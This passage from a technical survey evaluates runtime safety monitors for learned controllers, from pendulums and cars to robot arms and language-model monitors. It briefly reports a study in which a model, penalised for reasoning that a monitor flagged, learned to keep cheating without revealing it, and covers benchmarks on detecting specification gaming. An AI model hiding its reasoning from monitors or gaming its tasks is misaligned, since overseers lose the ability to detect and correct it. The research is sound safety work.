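⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets the size of the groups. With d = 0.11, a state with Q-values of 18.30 for left and 18.05 for right belongs with one at 18.34 and 18.10, since both give 167 and 165. A state with 18.40 for left gives 168 and goes into a different group. On the cart-pole, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.

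For each run, SMARLA keeps a list of ones and zeros recording which groups have occurred so far. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that each give a prediction, converts the list into a probability that the run will end in a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the forest on labelled runs of the same controller, 2,200 for the cart-pole, of which 215 were unsafe. At each step, the monitor calculates

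average prediction ± 1.96 × (spread between trees) / √(number of trees)

and raises an alarm when the upper end of this range reaches 50 percent.

They tested one trained controller on each of three tasks, with 1,000 runs per task.

| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart leaves the track | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
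| Mountain car | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 | 57 |
| Highway driving | Collision | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 | 1 |

On cart-pole, the average alarm came at step 41, leaving about two seconds at the usual 50 steps a second. Waiting until the lower end of the range reached 50 percent removed all 11 false alarms, but the latest alarm then left only eight steps, or 0.16 seconds.

However, a violation on the cart-pole meant only that the cart had left the track, so a run in which the pole fell but the cart stayed on would have counted as safe. Running off the track is usually a slow failure, and a threshold on the sum x + v/λ + l z from the earlier calculation might predict it just as well. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared several learning methods for their monitor but did not test it against a simple threshold, so their experiment doesn't show that the Q-values were necessary.

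The monitor did worse on highway driving, where it missed about a third of the collisions, and the counts suggest that roughly half of its alarms were false. The paper reports a recall of 96.6 percent after ten steps because it averages the results for safe and unsafe runs, weighted by how many there were of each. Since 941 of the 1,000 runs were safe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1 percent on this measure. Counting how often each group occurred, rather than only whether it occurred, made later predictions more accurate but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

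Entries in the list of groups change from zero to one but never back. This is a problem for a pendulum that runs for hours, because a single bad moment stays on record after the rod has recovered, and the list eventually contains nearly every group the controller can visit. A monitor for continuous use would have to clear old entries.

SMARLA also depends closely on the controller, even though it sits outside it. Retraining the network changes its Q-values, so the same physical state may move to a different group, and the forest's predictions may no longer apply. Engineers would have to record new runs, including failures, and retrain the monitor. This is harder with better controllers, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

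### When the safety layer assumes the wrong mass

Monitors based on physics don't need examples of failure, but they do need the right physical values. An earlier example described a pendulum whose safety layer intervened much more often when the mass was 0.7 times the expected value than when it was 1.3 times. The network in that study, *Learning When to Act*, decides both how hard to push and how long to hold the push before measuring again. If τ is the holding time, the safety layer predicts

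angle at the end = θ + τ ω + ½ τ² × modelled angular acceleration

If the predicted angle is too large, the layer replaces the push with one from a standard linear controller and measures again after the shortest permitted time.

In the same study's cart-pole tests, the safety layer intervened on 0.04 percent of steps at the expected mass and 13.9 percent at 0.7 times that mass, where the average holding time fell from 0.317 to 0.201 seconds. At 1.3 times the expected mass, the holding time was normal. The system stayed stable at all three masses, even though the layer still used the expected mass in its calculations. A conventional rule for choosing the holding time, based on the same wrong model, failed at 0.7 times the expected mass on both the pendulum and the cart-pole.

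A lighter pendulum needs more help because each push has a larger effect than the model predicts, even though the motor can recover it from a wider lean. If the example rod starts at z = 0.05 and the motor holds a correcting torque of 1 N·m for 0.4 seconds, z would end at −0.08 with the expected 1 kg weight. With 0.7 kg, it ends at −0.19, so the rod overshoots and needs another strong correction.

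The intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of danger. For the example pendulum, the limit on |z| rises to 0.29 when the mass is multiplied by 0.7 and falls to 0.157 when it is multiplied by 1.3. At any given z, the heavier rod is closer to the point where it can't be recovered, yet a safety layer may intervene less because the pushes no longer overshoot. A tester who saw only the intervention rates could conclude that the heavier rod was safer.

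The layer worked despite the wrong mass because its angle measurements were correct and it could adjust its correction a moment later. It might not work with a larger error, or with a wrong mass and a biased sensor together.

When *Learning When to Act* trained a network on masses that varied by up to 40 percent, the sensitivity to a light cart-pole disappeared with almost no loss of normal performance. The controller's training therefore affected how often the safety layer had to act. The layer also affected the controller, because the network normally trained with the layer on and was penalized for every intervention. Networks trained without the layer had to measure more often, and on the cart-pole the cart strayed about twice as far.

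### How training can make a monitor less effective

One might expect better training to help the whole system, or at least do no harm. Engineers would like to test the controller and the monitor separately and multiply the results:

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

Here *coverage* is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor prevents an accident. If coverage stayed constant, engineers could measure it once and reuse the result for every new version of the controller.

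Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this can go wrong. They saved a neural network at five stages of learning to drive a simulated car. A fixed monitor used a separate laser sensor to detect obstacles and trigger the emergency brake. They ran each saved version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same trips with it. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so an earlier false alarm could not change the trip.

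Three of the five versions show the main result. The figures are for roads with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Version 5 crashed 26 percent less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 percent more often with it. This reversal appeared at all four traffic levels, although the difference on the quietest roads was only 4 percent and could be chance. Anyone who had reused version 2's coverage for version 5 would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over traffic levels.

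Terrosi and colleagues' explanation is that training had taught the network to handle many situations that the monitor could also handle, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were too hard for the monitor. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't sort the crashes by type, so it doesn't establish which kinds became more common.

Suppose a pendulum monitor prevents 90 percent of falls that develop slowly, such as those from growing swings, and 10 percent of falls from a sudden wrong push. Suppose also that engineers test three versions of a learned controller for 10,000 runs each.

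| Controller | Slow failures | Sudden failures | Coverage | Falls with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Retrained, fewer slow failures | 10 | 20 | 37% | 19 |
| Retrained, fewer slow but more sudden failures | 10 | 30 | 30% | 28 |

In the second row, coverage halves but the pendulum falls less often. If the monitor is unchanged, training that only removes failures cannot make the complete system worse. The system gets worse only in the third row, where training has also added failures that the monitor seldom catches. Something similar must have happened between versions 2 and 5 of the driving network, because the rate of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent went up.

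The driving experiment used one training history and a car that still crashed about once every two to three kilometres without help. Terrosi and colleagues present it as proof that the effect can occur and don't claim to know how common it is. Their setup also left out accidents caused by the monitor, such as a rear-end collision after unnecessary braking. They suggest that training a controller on the monitor's alarms might reduce coverage further, since the controller would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor detects. *Learning When to Act* trains its networks in a similar way, but its experiments do not measure whether coverage falls.

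### Scoring a monitor and a controller together

A miss rate or lead time applies only to one monitor paired with one version of one controller. A tester should record the exact version of the network with the score and repeat the test after any retraining. Rerunning the cases where the old network failed is useful but not enough, because the new network may fail in different ones.

The Simplex guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the network. But retraining can change how often the monitor interrupts the network, so the false-alarm rate needs to be measured again even with Simplex.

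Terrosi and colleagues point out that testing the complete system after every change takes much more work than testing its parts separately. That may be prohibitive for a car, but pendulum tests are quick to repeat, so there is little reason for a pendulum benchmark to rely on a single network.

Testing several networks also shows whether a monitor works with a family of controllers. Suppose a monitor meets its target with all 16 tested networks from one training method. At 95 percent confidence, it could still fall short with up to 17 percent of the networks the method produces. More runs with the same 16 networks would hardly change that figure.

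## Whether results on the pendulum predict results on larger learned systems

Suppose a monitor raises the alarm in time in 95 percent of the pendulum runs that would otherwise end in a fall. Its builder installs it on a robot and expects it to do about as well there. That expectation depends on six premises:

1. The monitor measures the variables that determine whether the system is safe.
2. People agree on what counts as a failure.
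3. The failures that happen in use resemble the ones tested.
4. The alarm comes early enough to act on.
5. A safe fallback exists.
6. The controller doesn't change in response to the monitor.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each premise holds for the pendulum and for three larger systems.

| Premise | Pendulum | Camera-guided vehicle | Robot arm driven by images and instructions | Text-generating model |
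|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor measures what determines safety | Yes, while the sensors work | Partly | In simulation, rarely in a real room | Partly, since harm depends on how people use the text |
| Agreed definition of failure | Yes | For collisions | For leaving a set area | For some kinds of misbehaviour |
| Failures in use resemble those tested | Largely | In part | Unknown | Often not |
| Alarm comes in time | For slower failures | Usually, at low speed | For slower failures | Usually, if the check comes before anyone acts on the text |
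| Safe fallback exists | While the motor works | Usually, by stopping | Usually, by locking the arm | Usually, by withholding the text |
| Controller doesn't change in response | Yes, if the tester fixes it | Until retraining | Until retraining | Doubtful, if training uses the alarms |

The pendulum is harder than the larger systems in some rows. A vehicle can usually stop, and a program can hold back a text until the check finishes, but the rod keeps falling while the monitor computes. A monitor that is fast enough for a one-metre rod is therefore fast enough for many larger systems, provided that it runs on the same hardware and has no more computing to do. Fallbacks are also often easier on the larger systems, but stopping is dangerous on a motorway, and withholding a text-generating model's next message won't restore a file the model has already deleted by running a command.

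Measurement is much harder on systems other than the pendulum, and researchers often assume it is accurate. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor knows the map, the car's state and the positions of all obstacles without error, which lets them study prediction separately from perception. In some of their tests, the car's controller receives corrupted distance readings while the monitor receives the true position. On a real car, both would probably depend on the same sensors.

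Definitions of failure also become less reliable. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a race car must stay at least 5.4 metres from every other car on a track whose lanes are 5 metres wide. Two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes are only 5 metres apart, so the rule counts ordinary overtaking as a failure. A monitor could score well by predicting these events without being good at predicting crashes.

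Physics gives the third premise some support on the pendulum, because every fall passes through the same limit on z, whatever its cause. Nobody has a comparable quantity for text. Insecure code and flattery are both misbehaviour, but there is no obvious reason why a monitor that detects one would detect the other.

As for the last premise, retraining can already make a fixed monitor less effective on a simulated car. With language models, the training may work directly against the monitor. In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor had flagged as cheating. They reported that heavy training of this kind taught the model to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. Pendulum benchmarks normally use a fixed controller, so they can't reveal this problem.

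### The same architecture on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built versions of their Simplex system for the Furuta pendulum and for a rover that drove itself along a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons set the rover's speed and turning rate. Its only inputs were three distances, to the front and to either side, measured by a LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser light. The rover also had a camera, but it was used to detect a printed code at the end of the course, so the experiment is not much of a test of camera-guided driving.

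The monitor used the same three distances and ignored the camera, because distance estimates from images are less accurate and depend on the lighting. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor limited the rover first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1. If the obstacle came closer still, the monitor stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could continue.

Nesti and colleagues drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR scan, which takes 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover in the turns, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

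These were demonstration runs, like the ones on the pendulum. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates for either system, so readers cannot use it to check whether results on one predict results on the other. The attack run also exceeded the speed for which the side zones were designed. Nesti and colleagues kept those zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover too often in a corridor only two metres wide, and they judged this safe because the network normally drove at no more than 1 metre per second. One successful run at up to twice that speed is weak evidence that the zones are large enough.

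The researchers had to measure even the timing again on the rover. On the pendulum, the monitor ran under a real-time operating system with a 4-millisecond control cycle. On the rover, it ran under a stripped-down Linux with a 100-millisecond cycle, because the rover's sensors and motors needed Linux software. All 3,000 cycles that the researchers timed met the deadline.

### Five monitors on two cars

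Lin and colleagues tested five versions of one monitor on two simulated cars, so the versions' rankings on each car can be compared. The first car was an F1Tenth, a small model racing car, in a square of hallways 1.5 metres wide. Its controller steered using 21 laser distance readings, and the researchers created unfamiliar conditions by removing three or five of the readings or adding noise. The second was the race car on the two-lane track. Its controller received a grid showing nearby vehicles. It trained with one other car on the track and then had to drive with up to five.

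On both cars, the monitor used the last five states to predict the next five. It raised an alarm if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeded the required minimum by less than a safety margin. The simplest version had no margin. Two others calculated a fixed margin from earlier prediction errors, and one of these also allowed for a limited change in conditions. The fourth version adjusted its margin during the run, and the fifth also retrained its prediction network on runs it had predicted badly.

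The table gives recall (the detection rate) followed by precision, both averaged over ten trials.

| Version | F1Tenth, five readings missing | F1Tenth, strongest noise | Race car, five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Fixed margin | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Fixed margin allowing for change | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
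| Adaptive margin | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For recall, the race car's ranking has a correlation of 1 with the noisy F1Tenth's and 0.97 with that of the F1Tenth with missing readings. For precision, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.31. But the two F1Tenth conditions have a precision correlation of only 0.36. Changing the fault on one car therefore altered the precision ranking about as much as changing the car did.

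This is only slightly encouraging, because both systems are cars and the five monitors are versions of one design. A version with a larger margin raises more alarms on any system, which raises recall and usually lowers precision, so some of the agreement was inevitable. The retrained version had already learned from runs under the new conditions.

The scores carried over less well than the rankings. The adaptive version's precision was 0.92 with missing readings, 0.61 with noise and 0.54 on the race car. Someone who knew only the first figure would have expected about one in 12 alarms on the race car to be false, but nearly half were.

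### A barrier test on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues applied their betting test for barrier certificates first to small mathematical systems and then to a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller was π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe only if the robot left a box-shaped workspace, so breaking the bottle inside the box would have counted as safe.

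The researchers injected six faults. Three rotated the arm's commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands, and two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They ran each fault from ten starting states in each of the three tasks, for a total of 180 runs. The robot left the workspace in 83 runs without the monitor and in 19 when the monitor's alarm locked the arm.

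The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9.5 percent. It raised alarms in 137 of the faulty runs, but only 83 faulty runs were unsafe without the monitor, so at least 54 alarms stopped an arm that would have stayed inside the workspace. With the 10-newton push, for example, the arm never left the workspace, but half of the runs triggered an alarm.

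Calculating the barrier and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1 percent of the 50 milliseconds between commands. The monitor took much longer to react because the evidence needs many steps to build up. In some runs the arm left the workspace after 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, before there was enough evidence for an alarm, and a faster computer would not have helped. When the alarm came before the arm would have left, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

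The choice of threshold made a large difference. On the small systems, Cao and colleagues' default was a "patient" threshold that starts high and falls during the run. On the robot, they used an "impatient" one that starts low. The arm left the workspace in 19 runs with the impatient threshold, but would have done so in 40 with a constant threshold and 65 with the default. However, the impatient threshold raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent, and that limit applies only if the barrier is valid.

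The size of the benefit on a small system would also have been a poor guide to its size on the robot. Stopping at the alarm prevented 47 percent of the unsafe runs on the oscillator with a neural-network controller. On the robot, it prevented 22 percent with the same threshold and 77 percent with the impatient threshold.

The barrier's inputs were 134 numbers taken directly from the simulator, including the exact positions of the objects, while the controller worked from images. In a real kitchen, another system would have to estimate those positions, and its errors would affect the monitor.

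All three groups of researchers kept a procedure and rebuilt much of what makes it work on a particular system.

| Study | What carried over | What the researchers rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum and rover | Isolated monitor that switches to a fallback | Danger score, thresholds, fallback, operating system |
| Lin and colleagues, two cars | Prediction of five steps, rules for setting the margin, retraining | Prediction network, training data, minimum distance |
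| Cao and colleagues, small systems and robot arm | Betting rule and its settings | Barrier for each task, unsafe region, threshold, fallback |

A detection rate depends on both columns. Results on a simple system are therefore better evidence for the procedure than for the finished monitor.

### The case for simple tests

A failure on a simple system can be strong evidence against a monitor, even if a pass is only weak evidence for it. Suppose 30 percent of candidate monitors would work on a certain robot, and that 95 percent of those would pass a pendulum test, along with 60 percent of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a monitor works on the robot only from 30 to 40 percent, while a failure lowers it to 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance will appear whenever the pendulum test is easy for good monitors and fairly easy for bad ones. It doesn't apply to monitors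 built for one kind of system. The rover's distance zones, for example, would be useless on a pendulum, but that doesn't count against their use on the rover.

Simple tests are also good at exposing programming mistakes. In the betting test, the monitor must choose its bet before it sees the next measurement. Suppose a program mistakenly uses the new measurement and bets only when the barrier has risen. On a healthy pendulum whose barrier goes up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, a betting fraction of 5 would multiply the evidence by 1.05 on half of the steps. The evidence would reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about 124 steps, or two and a half seconds. A tester who saw a false alarm in nearly every healthy run would know the code was wrong, because a correct program has at most a one in 20 chance of raising a false alarm in a healthy run.

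Timing faults can be easier to find on the simple system than on the complex one. A 10-millisecond stall leaves the rover's computer 90 milliseconds of its cycle and may go unnoticed. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the same stall would last two and a half control cycles.

Checking a statistical guarantee takes many runs, and runs on simple systems take little compute. Cao and colleagues simulated each of their small systems a million times. If a mistake had doubled the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent, 1,000 healthy runs would contain about 100 false alarms instead of 50, a difference that is hard to miss. In 30 healthy runs of the robot arm, the expected number would rise only from 1.5 to 3, which could easily be chance.

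A simple system can also show what a guarantee is worth in practice. Lin and colleagues' adaptive margin promises that, over a long time, the true clearance will be worse than the margin allowed for on only 10 percent of steps. To achieve this, the monitor updates its permitted error rate δ after each step:

new δ = δ + 0.005 × (0.1 − e)

Here e is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers δ by 0.0045, which makes the margin larger. Starting from 0.1, it can take 23 errors in a row to bring δ below zero. The margin then becomes unlimited, and the monitor raises an alarm regardless of its prediction.

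At 50 steps a second, 23 steps take 0.46 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.45 seconds after which the example rod with a dead motor becomes unrecoverable. In the worst case, the margin could therefore be too small during the entire fall without breaking the guarantee. The monitor also can't check a prediction until five steps later, which makes the delay longer. In practice the margin would probably grow sooner, because the monitor calculates it from a record that includes recent errors, but the guarantee doesn't require this. The same weakness exists on a car, where it is harder to spot because nobody can calculate exactly when a crash becomes unavoidable.

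*Generalization Analogies*, published in 2023 by Clymer, Baker and colleagues, offers a more general argument for starting with systems whose failures are easy to measure. When people can't reliably check the results of an AI system's tasks, they can't directly score a method for making it follow instructions. The paper proposes testing the method on analogous tasks where the testers know the answers. Clymer and colleagues created 69 pairs of training and test conditions and collected the 15 hardest in a benchmark called GENIES. Models trained to judge answers often failed to learn whether an answer followed the instruction. Methods based on the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training but still failed often.

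Anyone who wants to use a monitor where failures are hard to label should first try it on a system where a tester can calculate the labels. That system also has to share the feature that makes the real task hard. An ordinary pendulum benchmark is a reasonable analogue for detecting a drifting sensor on a robot, but a poor one for detecting flattery in text, because on the pendulum the monitor is given the right variables and failure has a precise definition.

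A tester could make the pendulum more like a larger learned system by removing the premises one at a time. Giving the monitor blurred video of the rod instead of its angle would break the first premise. Training the monitor only on mild faults and then testing it on severe ones would break the third, and retraining the controller to avoid alarms would break the last. In each case, the tester would still know the true state and could calculate exactly how much the monitor's performance had dropped.

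### Monitors for language models

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of other models' work. Each of its 1,505 tasks comes with one acceptable response and one that shows misbehaviour, giving 3,010 samples. The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour: breaking a safety rule or exceeding a permission, for example by writing insecure code; letting a hint or social pressure distort an answer; and *specification gaming*, which means exploiting a loophole in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

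The monitors missed from under 10 percent to about 70 percent of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its judgement made it miss fewer broken safety rules but raise many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than 10 dollars per million output tokens, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the results do not show what the strongest current models can do.

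Defining failure took much more work than it does on a pendulum. For answers distorted by a hint, the researchers could use tasks with known solutions and check whether the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but real monitors also have to judge unclear cases. The monitors judged finished responses, so the benchmark does not measure lead time.

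Yang and colleagues also tested whether success on easy cases carries over to hard ones. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as a monitor. Training on insecure code reduced its miss rate for insecure code from 59 percent to zero, with 3 percent false alarms. But that monitor missed 86 percent of the specification gaming in programming tasks. A monitor trained on the full set of 153,581 samples missed 70 percent of the specification gaming it had not seen before, compared with 49 percent for the untrained model.

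A benchmark containing only insecure code would have ranked the trained monitor far above the untrained one, and a benchmark of specification gaming would have reversed the order. If a ranking can reverse between two kinds of misbehaviour in the same kind of system, a ranking from a pendulum is even less reliable for predicting how monitors will rank on text.

A false-alarm limit may carry over better, because engineers can set it again for each task. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises work by Mona Schirmer, Metod Jazbec and colleagues on CRC Monitor. A separate model, the verifier, scores a text as another model generates it, and CRC Monitor stops the generation as soon as the latest score drops below a threshold. To set this threshold, the researchers measure how often each candidate value would stop acceptable texts in a set of labelled examples.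 They add a small allowance for chance, then choose the value that catches the most bad texts without exceeding the user's false-alarm limit.

The article compares CRC Monitor with e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores. Its results are below, with a stated false-alarm limit of 20 percent for the first three rows.

| Task | Detected by CRC Monitor | Detected by e-valuator | Average point of alarm (CRC Monitor / e-valuator) |
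|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics by Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80% | 80% | 35% / 40% of the reasoning |
| Wrong mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% / 49% of the reasoning |
| Harmful conversations in FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% / 14% of the conversation |
| Harmful conversations in Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% / 55% of the conversation |

According to the article, CRC Monitor stayed within the false-alarm limit that the user had set, but it detected 99.5 percent of harmful conversations on FineHarm and only 32 percent on another dataset. The datasets used different verifiers, and FineHarm's had been trained on that dataset to detect harm, which probably explains part of the gap. Calibration can limit how often a monitor interrupts good work, but it can't help the monitor detect failures if the score it relies on is uninformative.

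The difference between the monitors also depended on the task. On the first three tasks, a tester would have found almost no difference in detection and might have preferred CRC Monitor because it is simpler and detects at least as early. On the fourth, e-valuator detected far more but took about twice as long. The 20 percent limit is also generous, since it allows the monitor to stop one good text in five.

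### Measuring whether rankings transfer

To find out how well the pendulum predicts results on larger systems, someone would have to run the same varied group of monitors on both and compare the results. The rover and robot arm studies don't allow this comparison, because Nesti and colleagues measured no detection rates and Cao and colleagues reported results for only one of their betting rules on the robot.

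An experiment could use 20 monitors from different families, such as residual detectors, trained classifiers, reachability checks and barrier tests. Each would have to run on a pendulum, a simulated car and a simulated robot arm. The experiment should include monitors that do badly on the pendulum. If researchers tested only the successful ones on the robot arm, they couldn't tell whether the others would have failed there too.

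Before the experiment, the testers would set rules for adapting a monitor to a new system, including how much data and computing time each builder may use. Otherwise the experiment might measure how much effort the builders put into each version. The testers would set every threshold to give false alarms in 1 percent of healthy runs. They would choose fault severities by their effect on the controller, so that a "moderate" fault causes failure in about half of the runs on every system. The score would be the share of failing runs in which the alarm came early enough for the fallback to work.

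With n monitors, and d the difference between a monitor's rank on the pendulum and its rank on the robot, the rank correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Twenty monitors would give only a rough answer. If the correlation were 0.6, a standard approximation puts the 95 percent confidence interval at about 0.2 to 0.8. With 50 monitors, it would narrow to about 0.4 to 0.75. The intervals would be wider if some monitors were variants of the same design, because variants tend to succeed and fail together.

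The testers would need two baselines to judge how well the pendulum predicts the monitors' ranking on the robot. The first is how closely the rankings from two halves of the robot runs agree, because the pendulum can't be expected to predict the ranking better than the robot's own data do. The second is how well the car predicts the ranking. If the pendulum did about as well as the car, there would be little reason to pay for car tests when choosing which monitors to try on the robot.

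The testers should report the scores along with the correlation. The same monitor could rank first on both systems while catching 95 percent of failures on the pendulum and only 20 percent on the robot. The robot would still need a better monitor, even though the rankings agreed on the best one.
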